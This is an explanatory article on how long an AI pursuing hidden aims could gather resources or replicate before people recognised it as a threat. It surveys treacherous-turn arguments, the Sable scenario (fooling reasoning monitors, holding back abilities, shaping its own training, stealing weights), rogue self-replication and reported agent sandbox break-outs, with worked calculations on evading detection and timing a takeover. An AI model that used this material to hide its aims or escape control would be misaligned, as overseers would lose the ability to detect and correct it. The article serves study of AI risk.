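# How long an AI could build an advantage or spread before people saw it as a threat

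## What the window is and what sets its length

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain the power to override human decisions. For decades the idea appeared mostly in theory and science fiction. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that researchers and experts found it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Many accounts of a takeover begin with a period when nothing seems wrong.

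Suppose a company trains an AI model and lets it manage the firm's cloud-computing accounts. The model does the work well, but it also has an aim that nobody gave it. Each week it rents slightly more computing power than the work needs and uses the surplus to run extra copies of itself. The bills rise slowly, no files go missing, and the managers give the model more accounts because it has been so reliable. By the time an auditor asks about a row of payments, thousands of copies are running on rented machines in several countries, and closing the company's own accounts stops only a few of them.

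An army might switch on a new AI system in the middle of a war and have it turn against its operators the same night. This scenario is closer to the ones in films and may be more frightening than the quiet one, but everyone involved would know which system was the problem and want it shut off. In the quiet scenario, the people who could easily have stopped the model in its second week had no reason to try.

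The *window* is the time between an AI's first steps towards an unsanctioned goal and the moment people act effectively against it. Three moments matter along the way: *noticing*, when someone sees something odd, such as the auditor's row of payments; *recognition*, when someone understands that an AI is acting against its operators; and *response*, when someone acts to stop it.

Days or months can separate these moments, because an odd payment has many mundane explanations, such as a billing error, a careless employee or an ordinary thief, and people rightly consider those first. The moments also need not come in that order. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, saw an intruder in its systems and, according to the security firm Trend Micro, spent five days defending itself without knowing whose AI model was behind the attack. Such a response can protect one victim and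 still leave the window open, since the AI may carry on elsewhere. Trend Micro attributes the gap to the fact that "intent is invisible in telemetry", meaning that the data computers record about their own activity show what an intruder did but not why.

Even formal warning systems depend heavily on people noticing a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has drawn up a scale of warning levels for loss of control over AI. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 0 as normal operation with "no observed indicators" of trouble in research, testing or live use. The model with the cloud accounts would stay at Level 0 for months, because a scale of this sort can rank only incidents that people know about. In August 2026 the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, based on what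 people had seen by then.

A fourth moment to consider alongside these three is the *point of no return*, after which even a determined response would fail. An AI might reach it by having copies in too many places to find, or by becoming so useful that switching it off would do unbearable damage. The window closes only if an effective response comes first. A long window is therefore not disastrous in itself, since an AI could sit on a forgotten server for three years without gaining any advantage. But two weeks could be fatal if that were long enough for an AI to reach the point of no return.

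### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and working from inside

Most people know AI as a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the next one. An *agent* is an AI model set up to act in steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next one, often for hours and without a person approving each step. *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, a post for people who have never used an agent, came from its author's conversations with friends who could not picture what an AI's "escape" involved.

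A trained model is a large file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have enough suitable computers. The weights normally stay on machines that the developer controls, even when the agent's commands reach other systems. A *sandbox* is a closed computer environment meant to keep those commands away from other systems and the internet. Developers use sandboxes mainly for risky tests. In Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, an expert describes a test in which OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. The company switched off the usual safety filters to see the full extent of the models' ability, and cut the test environment off from the internet as a precaution.

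An agent can get out of its sandbox while its weights stay on the developer's systems. The developer can then still halt the agent by stopping the model, though any damage it has done, or any program it has left running elsewhere, remains. *Exfiltration* means copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems without permission. After that, the developer can no longer halt the model this way, because deleting its own copy doesn't stop the other one from running.

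Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four types of rogue AI activity that headlines tend to lump together. Sourbut argues that people who confuse them will overreact to some dangers and be complacent about others.

*Breaking in* is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the cost at trillions of dollars a year worldwide but still calls the problem largely manageable, because much of defence consists of finding weak points as soon as attackers do and fixing them. *Breaking out* is an agent's escape from the environment meant to contain it. AI agents have now done both. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging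 Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them.

*Full escape* goes further, with the AI running permanently on computers outside its developer's control. In *insider infiltration*, the AI works against an organisation from within, without needing to escape. In October 2026 Sourbut still classed both as hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* makes a related distinction between stolen weights running on outside machines and a model running without authorisation in the laboratory's own datacenter.

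An AI that builds an advantage inside the company developing it may be harder to notice than one that spreads outside. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how this might happen where agents already help to build AI. They could sabotage safety work, infect the systems used for development and set up an "unauthorized internal deployment", a set of copies serving purposes the company knows nothing about. The paper also warns that agents could tamper with an AI system's software and other components in ways "hard to notice and costly to revert". Such damage would delay detection and then weaken the response.

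The four types affect the length of the window mainly through who could notice the AI. A break-in has a victim, often one with security staff whose job is to look for intruders. A break-out leaves traces in the developer's own records, but somebody has to read them. After a full escape, the people best placed to notice may be strangers, such as the firm that rents out the computers, and they may mistake the AI for an ordinary customer. The only people likely to notice an insider are its colleagues, who rely on it and on the same computers it has learned to use. Their one advantage over the other groups is that the machines are in their building.

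### Growth against detection

How long an AI needs depends on how fast its hidden resources grow. Copies that earn or seize the means to run more copies grow in proportion to their own number, and growth of that kind doubles in a fixed time, like savings at compound interest. If resources double every d days, then growing from a starting amount R0 to a target R takes

d × log2(R/R0) days,

where log2(R/R0) is the number of doublings between the two amounts. The figures that follow are an illustration, chosen for easy sums, and estimate nothing. Ten copies that grow to 10,240 have multiplied by 1,024, which takes ten doublings. With a doubling time of 10 days the AI needs 100 days. With a doubling time of 30 days it needs 300.

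Suppose people have a 1% chance of detecting the operation each day, whatever its size. The chance of it going undetected is 99% for one day, 0.99^100, or about 37%, for 100 days, and about 5% for 300 days. The slower AI is as hard to detect on any given day as the faster one, but it is more likely to be caught because it needs three times as many days.

A flat 1% risk of detection is too low for a large operation, however, because more copies run up more bills and any one of them can blunder. If the risk is instead 0.00001 per copy per day, ten copies face a risk of one in 10,000 each day, and 10,240 copies face about one in ten. Growing from 10 to 10,240 copies takes a total of about 148,000 copy-days at the fast rate and 443,000 at the slow one. Multiplying these by the risk per copy-day gives 1.48 and 4.43 expected detections. The chance of having none is e^−1.48, about 23%, for the fast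 AI and e^−4.43, about 1%, for the slow one. Roughly half of the total risk falls in the last doubling, when the operation is largest.

In both versions, an AI's odds of staying unseen depend on its doubling time multiplied by its risk of detection. Tripling the speed of growth therefore helps it stay unseen as much as cutting the risk to a third. However, growing faster may also raise the risk. An AI that grows three times as fast by taking three times the risk has the same odds of staying unseen as before, although it reaches the same size sooner.

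Whether the risk of detection stays flat or grows with the number of copies matters much more at larger sizes. Another ten doublings would take the fast AI from 10,240 copies to about ten million in 100 more days. With a flat risk of 1% a day, it has a 13% chance of reaching that size unseen. With the per-copy risk it has practically no chance, and there is already a 50% chance that it has been detected by the time it reaches about 4,800 copies (about 1,600 for the slow AI). Much of the disagreement about hidden growth is over whether a larger operation is easier to notice. A few thousand rented machines might go unnoticed among the accounts of a busy cloud company, but an unexplained claim on a large share of the world's AI chips surely would not.

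These calculations treat each day's chance of detection as independent, but real monitoring does not work like that. If a company's checks cannot detect a given kind of activity on Monday, they probably cannot detect it on Friday either. Suppose there is an even chance that the checks cannot detect the activity at all, and that otherwise they have a flat 1% chance of catching it each day. The slow AI's chance of going undetected for 300 days then rises from 5% to about 52%, and most of that 52% comes from the case where the checks cannot detect the activity.

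The larger omission is that detection need not lead to action. Suppose someone notices something odd on day 60, and a month of meetings and second opinions passes before anyone acts. An AI that doubles every 10 days grows from 640 copies to 5,120 in that month, which may be ruinous, while one that doubles every 30 days grows from 40 to 80, which is harmless.

The number of copies is also only a proxy. An AI might care more about money, better technology, or a place in so many businesses that nobody dares remove it, and none of these necessarily doubles at regular intervals. Growth can also stall for lack of chips or cash. No one knows what value of R would be enough. The AI might need what writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition, or a much smaller advantage might be enough to end in catastrophe.

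### Where the views part

Some writers expect an AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, then show different aims. They call this a treacherous turn. Others picture copies of an AI spreading across many computers, or an AI building an advantage inside the company that runs it. Still others think the window before people saw the threat would be short, or that the AI would achieve nothing in that time.

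The length of the window depends on the chance each day that people notice what the AI is doing, and on how long they then take to understand it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock agents down after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the systems' capabilities. If she is right, the daily chance of detection may be falling while agents become better able to use the time before they are detected.

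A hidden lead takes 100 days to double ten times if it doubles every 10 days, and ten years if it doubles once a year. Over ten years, staff leave, auditors change and companies replace their computers, so there are many chances for the secret to come out by accident. An AI that can improve its own technology in private might shorten the time a lot, but people dispute whether it could do so without large numbers of chips and laboratory experiments.

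An AI still depends on people, who do much of the work of supplying computers with electricity and spare parts. As long as that holds, an AI that killed people or drove them away would soon lose its own machines, however many copies it had. This dependence delays the point of no return. It can also lengthen the window, because an AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep seeming harmless.

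How much the length of the window matters depends on whether people can still stop the AI once they recognise it as a threat. If they can, a long window may lead to financial losses and embarrassment, but even a late discovery comes in time. If the AI's copies are too widely scattered, or the businesses and public services that rely on it cannot do without it, recognition comes too late to help, because people could have stopped the AI only before they were worried about it.

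## The view that an AI would prepare in secret before acting

If people could stop an AI only before they became worried about it, an AI with its own aims would have good reason to keep them from worrying. The idea dates back at least to Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program that spreads between computers learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret, and later turns on people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into an argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

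*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by Bostrom, summarizes his four stages of an AI takeover. In the first stage, researchers build a *seed AI*, a system that can help to improve its own design. As it gets better at this, it takes over most of the work. In the second stage, each improvement helps it find the next, causing an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in ability. By the end of this stage, in Bostrom's words, "the system is strongly superintelligent".

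In the next stage, covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan. It behaves pleasantly towards its programmers and hides its intentions so that they won't shut it down, and it escapes their controls if they get in its way. In the last stage, overt implementation, the AI is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it may begin by killing people to remove the opposition.

Six abilities, which Bostrom calls superpowers, would help the AI do all this: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Manipulation and hacking could help it escape control, and hacking could also get it computers and money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined, so an AI with the planning superpower would be better at planning than all the people it was deceiving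 put together.

The order of the stages affects the length of the window. Bostrom puts the explosion before the main period of deception, so his AI is already far stronger than its opponents when it begins preparing in secret, and it might not need long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's ranges for the explosion, the rise from human-level to superintelligent AI, as minutes to days if it is fast, months to years if moderate, and decades to centuries if slow. In a slow rise, the AI might spend years capable enough to have plans it needs to hide but too weak to survive if people discovered them.

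The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that extra intelligence would bring so much extra power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have never ruled them. An AI with that kind of advantage might prepare for a very long time without ever being ready to act.

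### The treacherous turn

The idea of a treacherous turn also comes from Bostrom, who introduces it with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, with years of data to support them, that smarter AI is safer. Then researchers test a seed AI in a sandbox. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. The AI had cooperated while it was weak, but once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

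The researchers in this story go wrong by applying a lesson from weak systems to one that can understand what the tests are for, not by ignoring a bad test result. *Treacherous Turn*, a short explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, describes why an AI's conduct could change as it gets stronger, even if its aims stay the same. A weak AI may get most of what it wants by trading with people, and it needs them not to switch it off or change its goals. A strong AI can take what it wants and resist people's attempts to stop or change it.

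An AI could also make a treacherous turn without any earlier deceit. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While its abilities are modest, it can do this only by being helpful and charming and by making money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. Until then, it would have passed a perfect lie detector test. If it isn't yet strong enough to carry out the plan, it starts hiding its intentions at that point, so the period of secret preparation lasts only from when it thinks of the plan until it attacks.

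If the theory is right, good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 possible AIs, 80 are safe, 15 are unsafe but too clumsy to hide it, and 5 are unsafe and able to fake any test. An AI that passes the tests can't be one of the clumsy 15, so the chance that it is safe rises from 80% to 80 in 85, or about 94%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't raise it further. To be more confident, people would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from the AI's internal workings, or a reason to think that skilled fakers are rare.

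### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the secret period in far more detail. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and one of its three parts tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just trained. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the length of most stages of the story.

In the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, on hard mathematical problems overnight for 16 hours, using 200,000 AI chips (GPUs). Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. After an hour it has developed a new way of thinking, and the monitors that Galvanic trained to spot thoughts of escape no longer work reliably. Sable realises that it could achieve more without its restrictions. It solves some of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann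 hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book as saying that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's successful reasoning, so it keeps repeating the thoughts that it wants its later versions to have. The engineers like the results, and their training reinforces those thoughts.

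Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights and gets hold of 2,000 GPUs, where one copy runs with nobody watching. It tries to make itself smarter but can't find a way that doesn't risk changing its goals. Instead it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model meant for the public, with weights of its own design.

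For the next two months, copies of Sable-mini earn money as remote freelancers, run scams, befriend lonely people and look for ways into biology laboratories. After another three months, Sable is most concerned with other companies' AIs. It spoils their training runs and stirs up scandals among their staff, but it still can't reach some military laboratories. Sable wants to weaken people without losing the infrastructure it still needs, so it gets an engineered virus released that gives people cancer about a month after a mild cold. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead. The survivors hand more and more work to machines, and they let Sable-mini design their treatments.

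Three years after its first night, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. This nearly reverses Bostrom's order, in which the AI is already superintelligent when it makes its secret plans. Sable has to hide for years while people could still defeat it.

People in the story notice events such as the scandals and the pandemic, but according to SuperSummary, nobody recognises that an AI is behind them. Each event has a human explanation, and the police even arrest a researcher over the virus, though he believed he was making a cure. People therefore never come to see Sable as a threat, and the pandemic, which might have exposed it, leaves them more dependent on it.

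Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of the Sable story as illustrations and only its ending as a prediction. They compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can predict its moves, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on parables where readers would expect evidence. The chess comparison suits the end of the Sable story better than the beginning. For three years Sable can't safely improve itself, depends on human infrastructure and worries about rivals. It could lose during that time, so it matters whether each of its moves would work.

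Some of Sable's secrecy in the book also comes from features that leading models did not have when AI in Context adapted the story for a 40-minute video. The book's Sable is a single mind spread over 200,000 chips, and it gets past its monitors by thinking in a form they don't recognise. The video's Sable reasons in language and runs as many separate copies, a change AI in Context made partly to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But an AI that reasons in language leaves something for its developers to read.

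### Waiting for decades

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a much longer wait, an idea he has called "Strategic Patience". He argues that software doesn't age, so a few decades might mean little to a superintelligence with long-term goals. It could spend them earning trust and working its way into energy grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, while its advice slowly shifted government policy. People would welcome it because it made life easier, and by the time it was ready to take control openly, they would depend on it too much to resist.

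The same dependence could develop without a plot. Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that businesses have a strong incentive to automate any job that a machine can do more cheaply, so power could pass to AIs one job at a time. An AI that secretly wanted power might then need only to work well and let this happen. It is hard to say when such an AI would have started building its advantage, because its first step towards its secret goal would look the same as ordinary work.

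Yampolskiy's argument is weakest where it relies on the AI being immortal. A model's weights can last indefinitely, but the model can't plan while it is in storage, and companies regularly replace the models they run. An AI that waits before acting would therefore have to stay in use, or make sure that something with the same aims does.

### When it pays to wait

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Yampolskiy disagree about how long the secret period would last, but a deliberate wait rests on the same four premises in each case:

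1. The AI has aims that last beyond its current task.
2. It expects people to resist those aims.
3. It gains more from waiting than it loses.
4. It can keep up the appearance of good behaviour for as long as it waits.

An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to wait. If its goals extend into the distant future, however, money and computing power will help with almost any of them, and being shut down will almost always get in the way. Developers want AI that can manage long projects, which gives them a reason to build systems with longer-term goals. Training might favour an AI that secretly plans to gain power later, because that plan gives it a motive to score well now, or it might favour a simpler AI that spends no effort on secret plans. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a short-term goal immediately, so the incident is evidence that AI can break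 rules but little evidence that it would wait before acting.

The second premise seems safe to assume for any AI whose aims would horrify people. Still, an AI that expects resistance could try to bargain. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that as taking over the world gets easier, the benefits of doing so can shrink compared with those of a compromise. If so, even an easy takeover might not be worth attempting. But a bargain may not last if one side keeps growing stronger, and both sides would know this when they made it.

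Simple arithmetic helps with the third premise. Let p(t) be the chance that a takeover attempt at time t would succeed, and let h be the risk, per unit of time, that the AI loses its opportunity before it acts. An AI that cares only about success should pick the time t that gives the largest value of

p(t) × e^(−ht).

Let p(t) be an AI's chance of success if it acts at time t, and h the rate at which it risks losing the ability to try. If p(t) rises more and more slowly, the AI should wait while its proportional rate of improvement, p′(t)/p(t), is greater than h, and act when the two are equal. For example, an AI with a 10% chance of success today and a 20% chance in a year should wait a year only if it has a better than even chance of still being able to try then.

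An AI could lose its chance to act while it prepares. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, concentrates on what developers might do. Further training could change the AI's goal. People might see only one unintelligible goal replacing another, but for the AI with the original goal, the change would be a catastrophe. The developers might also drop the model for a better one. Delay also looks risky because someone could discover the plan or a rival AI could act first.

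Suppose, for illustration, that in each month the AI faces a 3% risk of replacement, a 2% risk that training changes its aims, a 1% risk of discovery and a 1% risk that a rival moves first. Each risk is small, but together they leave the AI a 43% chance of avoiding all four for a year. If it would then have a 20% chance of success, its overall chance from waiting is about 8.6%, so it does better to act now with a 10% chance.

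Waiting for decades is much harder. If an AI faces a combined 10% risk each year of being discovered or replaced, it has about a 4% chance of lasting thirty years. It should therefore act immediately if its chance of success is above 4%, even if waiting would make success certain. At a 1% yearly risk, its chance of lasting is about 74%, so waiting makes sense. Yampolskiy's AI would therefore have to be almost safe from discovery and replacement before its long wait began, and an AI that secure would already have overcome much of the resistance it was waiting to outlast.

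An AI loses by being replaced only if its successor has different goals. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* warns that AIs that help build superintelligence guarantee their own replacement, but allows that they may see their successors as good proxies for their own goals. Bostrom considers an AI that, for this reason, doesn't care whether it is destroyed. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. Sable passes on its aims by influencing its own training. In the example with monthly risks, an AI that managed this would remove the dangers of replacement and retraining. Its chance of getting through the year would rise from 43% to 79%, which would make waiting worthwhile.

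The fourth premise is doubtful for an AI that is only just clever enough to deceive. People thought of the treacherous turn long ago, so an AI could presumably think of it before it was smarter than people or good at hiding. It would have to disguise its plans while using them, perhaps under developers who could inspect its reasoning or test it in fake surroundings that it took for real. A clumsy attempt at this stage could give people a *warning shot*, an incident that shows a danger clearly while they can still contain it.

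The longer AI stays at this level, the more chances people have to catch such an attempt. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one commenter estimates that a takeover would seem three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AIs before the AIs became obviously superintelligent. Another commenter replies that they doubt anyone can model such a period with much confidence.

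### Acting with a smaller advantage

In the usual story, the AI waits until it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considers two AIs that could each reach that position given enough time. The longer one of them prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

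More rivals increase the pressure. If each rival has a 5% chance of acting each month, the chance that no rival acts for a year is about 54% with one rival and about 9% with four.

Sotala suggests that an AI might only be trying to reach a position where it can act more freely and defend itself against stronger AIs, rather than trying to take over the world. It would then need fewer resources and could turn on its developers sooner.

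An AI could still do enormous harm. To do so, it would need what Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, calls a *major strategic advantage*, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. An AI could have such an advantage and yet lose everything when it acted. It also wouldn't have to be superhuman at everything. Great skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough, and Sotala says such skills could arrive anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

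In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations build AIs that don't share human values and aren't yet very capable. Many of these AIs suspect that another is ahead. They expect to fail if they turn on people, but think they would be even less likely to achieve their goals by continuing to cooperate. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Competition between AIs would probably shorten the time an AI could prepare unnoticed, but that time would still be dangerous. Competition might also produce warnings that a patient AI would never give. Once people had seen one AI turn on its makers, they would watch the others more closely, and any AI still waiting would have to expect a higher risk of discovery. Some might give up their plans, while others might act before the extra checks came in.

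### Whether an AI could keep so much hidden

Secret preparation requires a lot of practical work. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum examined takeover scenarios by Yudkowsky and two other writers on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, and concluded that they treated this work too lightly. Cotra imagines AI achieving decades of innovation in months. Karnofsky imagines AIs with a headquarters on property owned by human allies, where the authorities would struggle to find it.

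The critic replies that a shortage of thinking is often not what holds technology back. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Researchers publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, and science has not obviously sped up. An AI with a brilliant design would still need factories, materials and repeated tests, and would have to hide them all. If it used a human front man, it would depend on his loyalty, and a government could freeze the AI's money.

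Several commenters disagreed with the critic. One compared a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who finishes a video game far faster than a good ordinary player, and argued that enough intelligence can take the place of many experiments. This commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic might say three to ten years. Another thought that better simulations could replace some slow physical tests. On persuasion, AI models learn from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of people, and history has many examples of people who held power through an official ruler. But one commenter who thought the critic had overstated the obstacles to faster science agreed that developing major new technologies in secret would be difficult. That concession matters most for how long an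 AI could avoid being seen as a threat, because even if it could build new technology very quickly, it might have to do so where people could see it.

Sable also has to avoid serious mistakes for three years. If it runs a hundred separate schemes and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that none does is about 13%. Defenders of the story can reasonably answer that 2% may be too high, since police who uncover a scam will look for a human scammer and may stop once they find one of Sable's hired helpers. Someone would have to connect several such cases before suspecting an AI.

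Sotala answers the charge of implausibility by arguing that although any single story has too many details to be likely, an AI has many possible routes to power and needs only one to work. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger just because the Sable story seems far-fetched. But the argument doesn't show that any route would stay hidden for long, and some, such as a gradual handover of jobs to AI, would happen largely in public.

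*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper on how the American government might detect threats from AI, describes a similar scenario, which it calls "quite unlikely" on its own. In it, an AI wins the trust of company executives with a series of research breakthroughs, gathers resources and influence, and attempts a takeover once it is confident of overpowering humanity. The paper concludes that the best time to intervene is before automated research sets off an intelligence explosion, so it focuses on detecting the explosion and easing the race between companies that would drive it.

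## The view that an AI would escape and spread across many computers

In *rogue replication*, AI agents operate outside anyone's control, pay for or seize computers, and use them to run more copies of themselves. An AI that can make enough copies may not need secret factories or decades to build an advantage. People could probably stop any one copy easily, but they would have to stop all of them, and might not realise this until there were thousands.

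Rogue replication requires less of an AI than the long deceptions that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because an escaped copy no longer has to fool its developers. It has to pay for its computer, or steal one, and start another copy before somebody shuts it down. A model far short of superintelligence might manage that, so rogue replication could begin well before any AI could attempt a takeover.

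### From one copy to many

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in July 2023 and called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR wanted to know whether agents could "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges", and wrote 12 practical tasks to test parts of this. A model could pass them without stealing its own weights or escaping from its developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a version that focused more on hacking, deceiving people and surviving without human help.

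METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, as Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). To spread this way, an AI would have to escape, find money or computers, set up working copies and keep them running while people tried to remove them.

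How hard it would be for an AI to escape depends on the model. The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's machines, so an AI would have to copy them out. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it has nothing to escape from, and a person could set one loose on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts deliberate release by humans as one way people could lose control of AI. An agent could also spread without copying the weights, by copying only its instructions and memory to new machines and paying an AI company to run the model. Those files are tiny compared with a model, but the company could cut off the agent's access.

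An AI would need an income to keep its copies running. A small model of the kind that Air and colleagues tested runs on a single AI chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A larger model needs two chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Ten thousand copies of the small model would cost roughly $90 million to $175 million a year in chip rental alone.

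The population grows only if its income exceeds that cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the copies receive their income once a month and spend all of it on rent. If each copy earns k times its own rent, the population multiplies by k every month and doubles every

ln 2 / ln k months.

At k = 2 the population doubles every month, so ten copies become 10,240 in ten months. The same growth takes just over three years at k = 1.2 and almost twelve at k = 1.05. If k is below 1, the population shrinks. A modest change in the profit margin can therefore change the window by years. The margin would probably fall as the population grew, because copies would compete for the same freelance work or the same fraud victims. Copies that stole computers would pay no rent and could multiply much faster, but the computers' owners might notice.

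The copies would also need somewhere to keep their money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that cryptocurrencies let users open accounts and move funds without registering or identifying themselves, and that payments are irreversible. They warn that AI agents combined with such systems could become "unstoppable autonomous agents". But they say researchers still have to work out which of these threats are realistic.

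*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds an argument from evolution. Copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference will outlast the others and leave more copies behind. This can happen without any copy intending it. But selection requires differences between copies, and copies of the same file start out identical. Selection could begin only once some of them had changed their instructions or trained themselves further, and only if they passed those changes on.

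### Why shutdown becomes harder

Once copies of an AI are running on rented and stolen machines, no single company can stop them all. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, told the Associated Press that an AI on outside hardware would have "no one to turn you off". It would either pay for the service itself or run at the expense of people who didn't know it was there.

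Investigators would have to work out which cloud customers were really AI agents, then get each cloud company to act. The companies could be in many countries with different laws, and some governments may refuse to help. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described to the Associated Press a scenario in which people shut the model down in one place after another while it keeps appearing in Russia, where they can't reach it. He thinks this is unrealistic for now because few computers can run the best models.

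The copies that investigators miss can rebuild the population. If the population doubles monthly, a raid that removed 99% of it would set it back less than seven months, because the survivors would need fewer than seven doublings to regain their old numbers. Removing every copy is much harder. If investigators had a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would miss about ten of 10,240 copies on average, as many as the example began with, and their chance of finding them all would be about one in 28,000.

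That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Copies of the same model may use similar software and pay in similar ways, so a method that finds one of them may find thousands. Investigators also may not need to find every copy. If blocking payments or warning likely victims cut the copies' income enough to push k below 1, the population would shrink even if many copies stayed hidden. At k = 1.2, a fall in income of about 17% would stop the growth. However, if the model were open-weight, its weights would still be online after the last rogue copy was gone, so someone could start a new population straight away.

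### Amodei's warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, and more as AI improved, unless developers added the necessary safeguards. Berkowitz reported the warning on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026), so his six to twelve months run from March to September 2027.

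Amodei gives two reasons. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The second is that he was alarmed by the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They did little economic damage, but he argues that a much more capable swarm that ignored its instructions in the same way could cause a catastrophe.

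He warns about what a swarm could do without predicting that one will do it, and he thinks companies can avoid the danger by slowing down, letting outside evaluators work inside them and taking more time over safety. Still, six to twelve months is a short time for abilities to grow from breaking into one company to holding the whole internet, and he says little about how the swarm would get computers, pay for them or keep them.

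Security experts disagree about whether this is plausible. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms could already do "many billions in damage" by compromising just a few software suppliers that many organisations use. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, partly because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, calls the idea "far-fetched" and complains that people can invent endless plots if they never have to explain how the concept would become reality.

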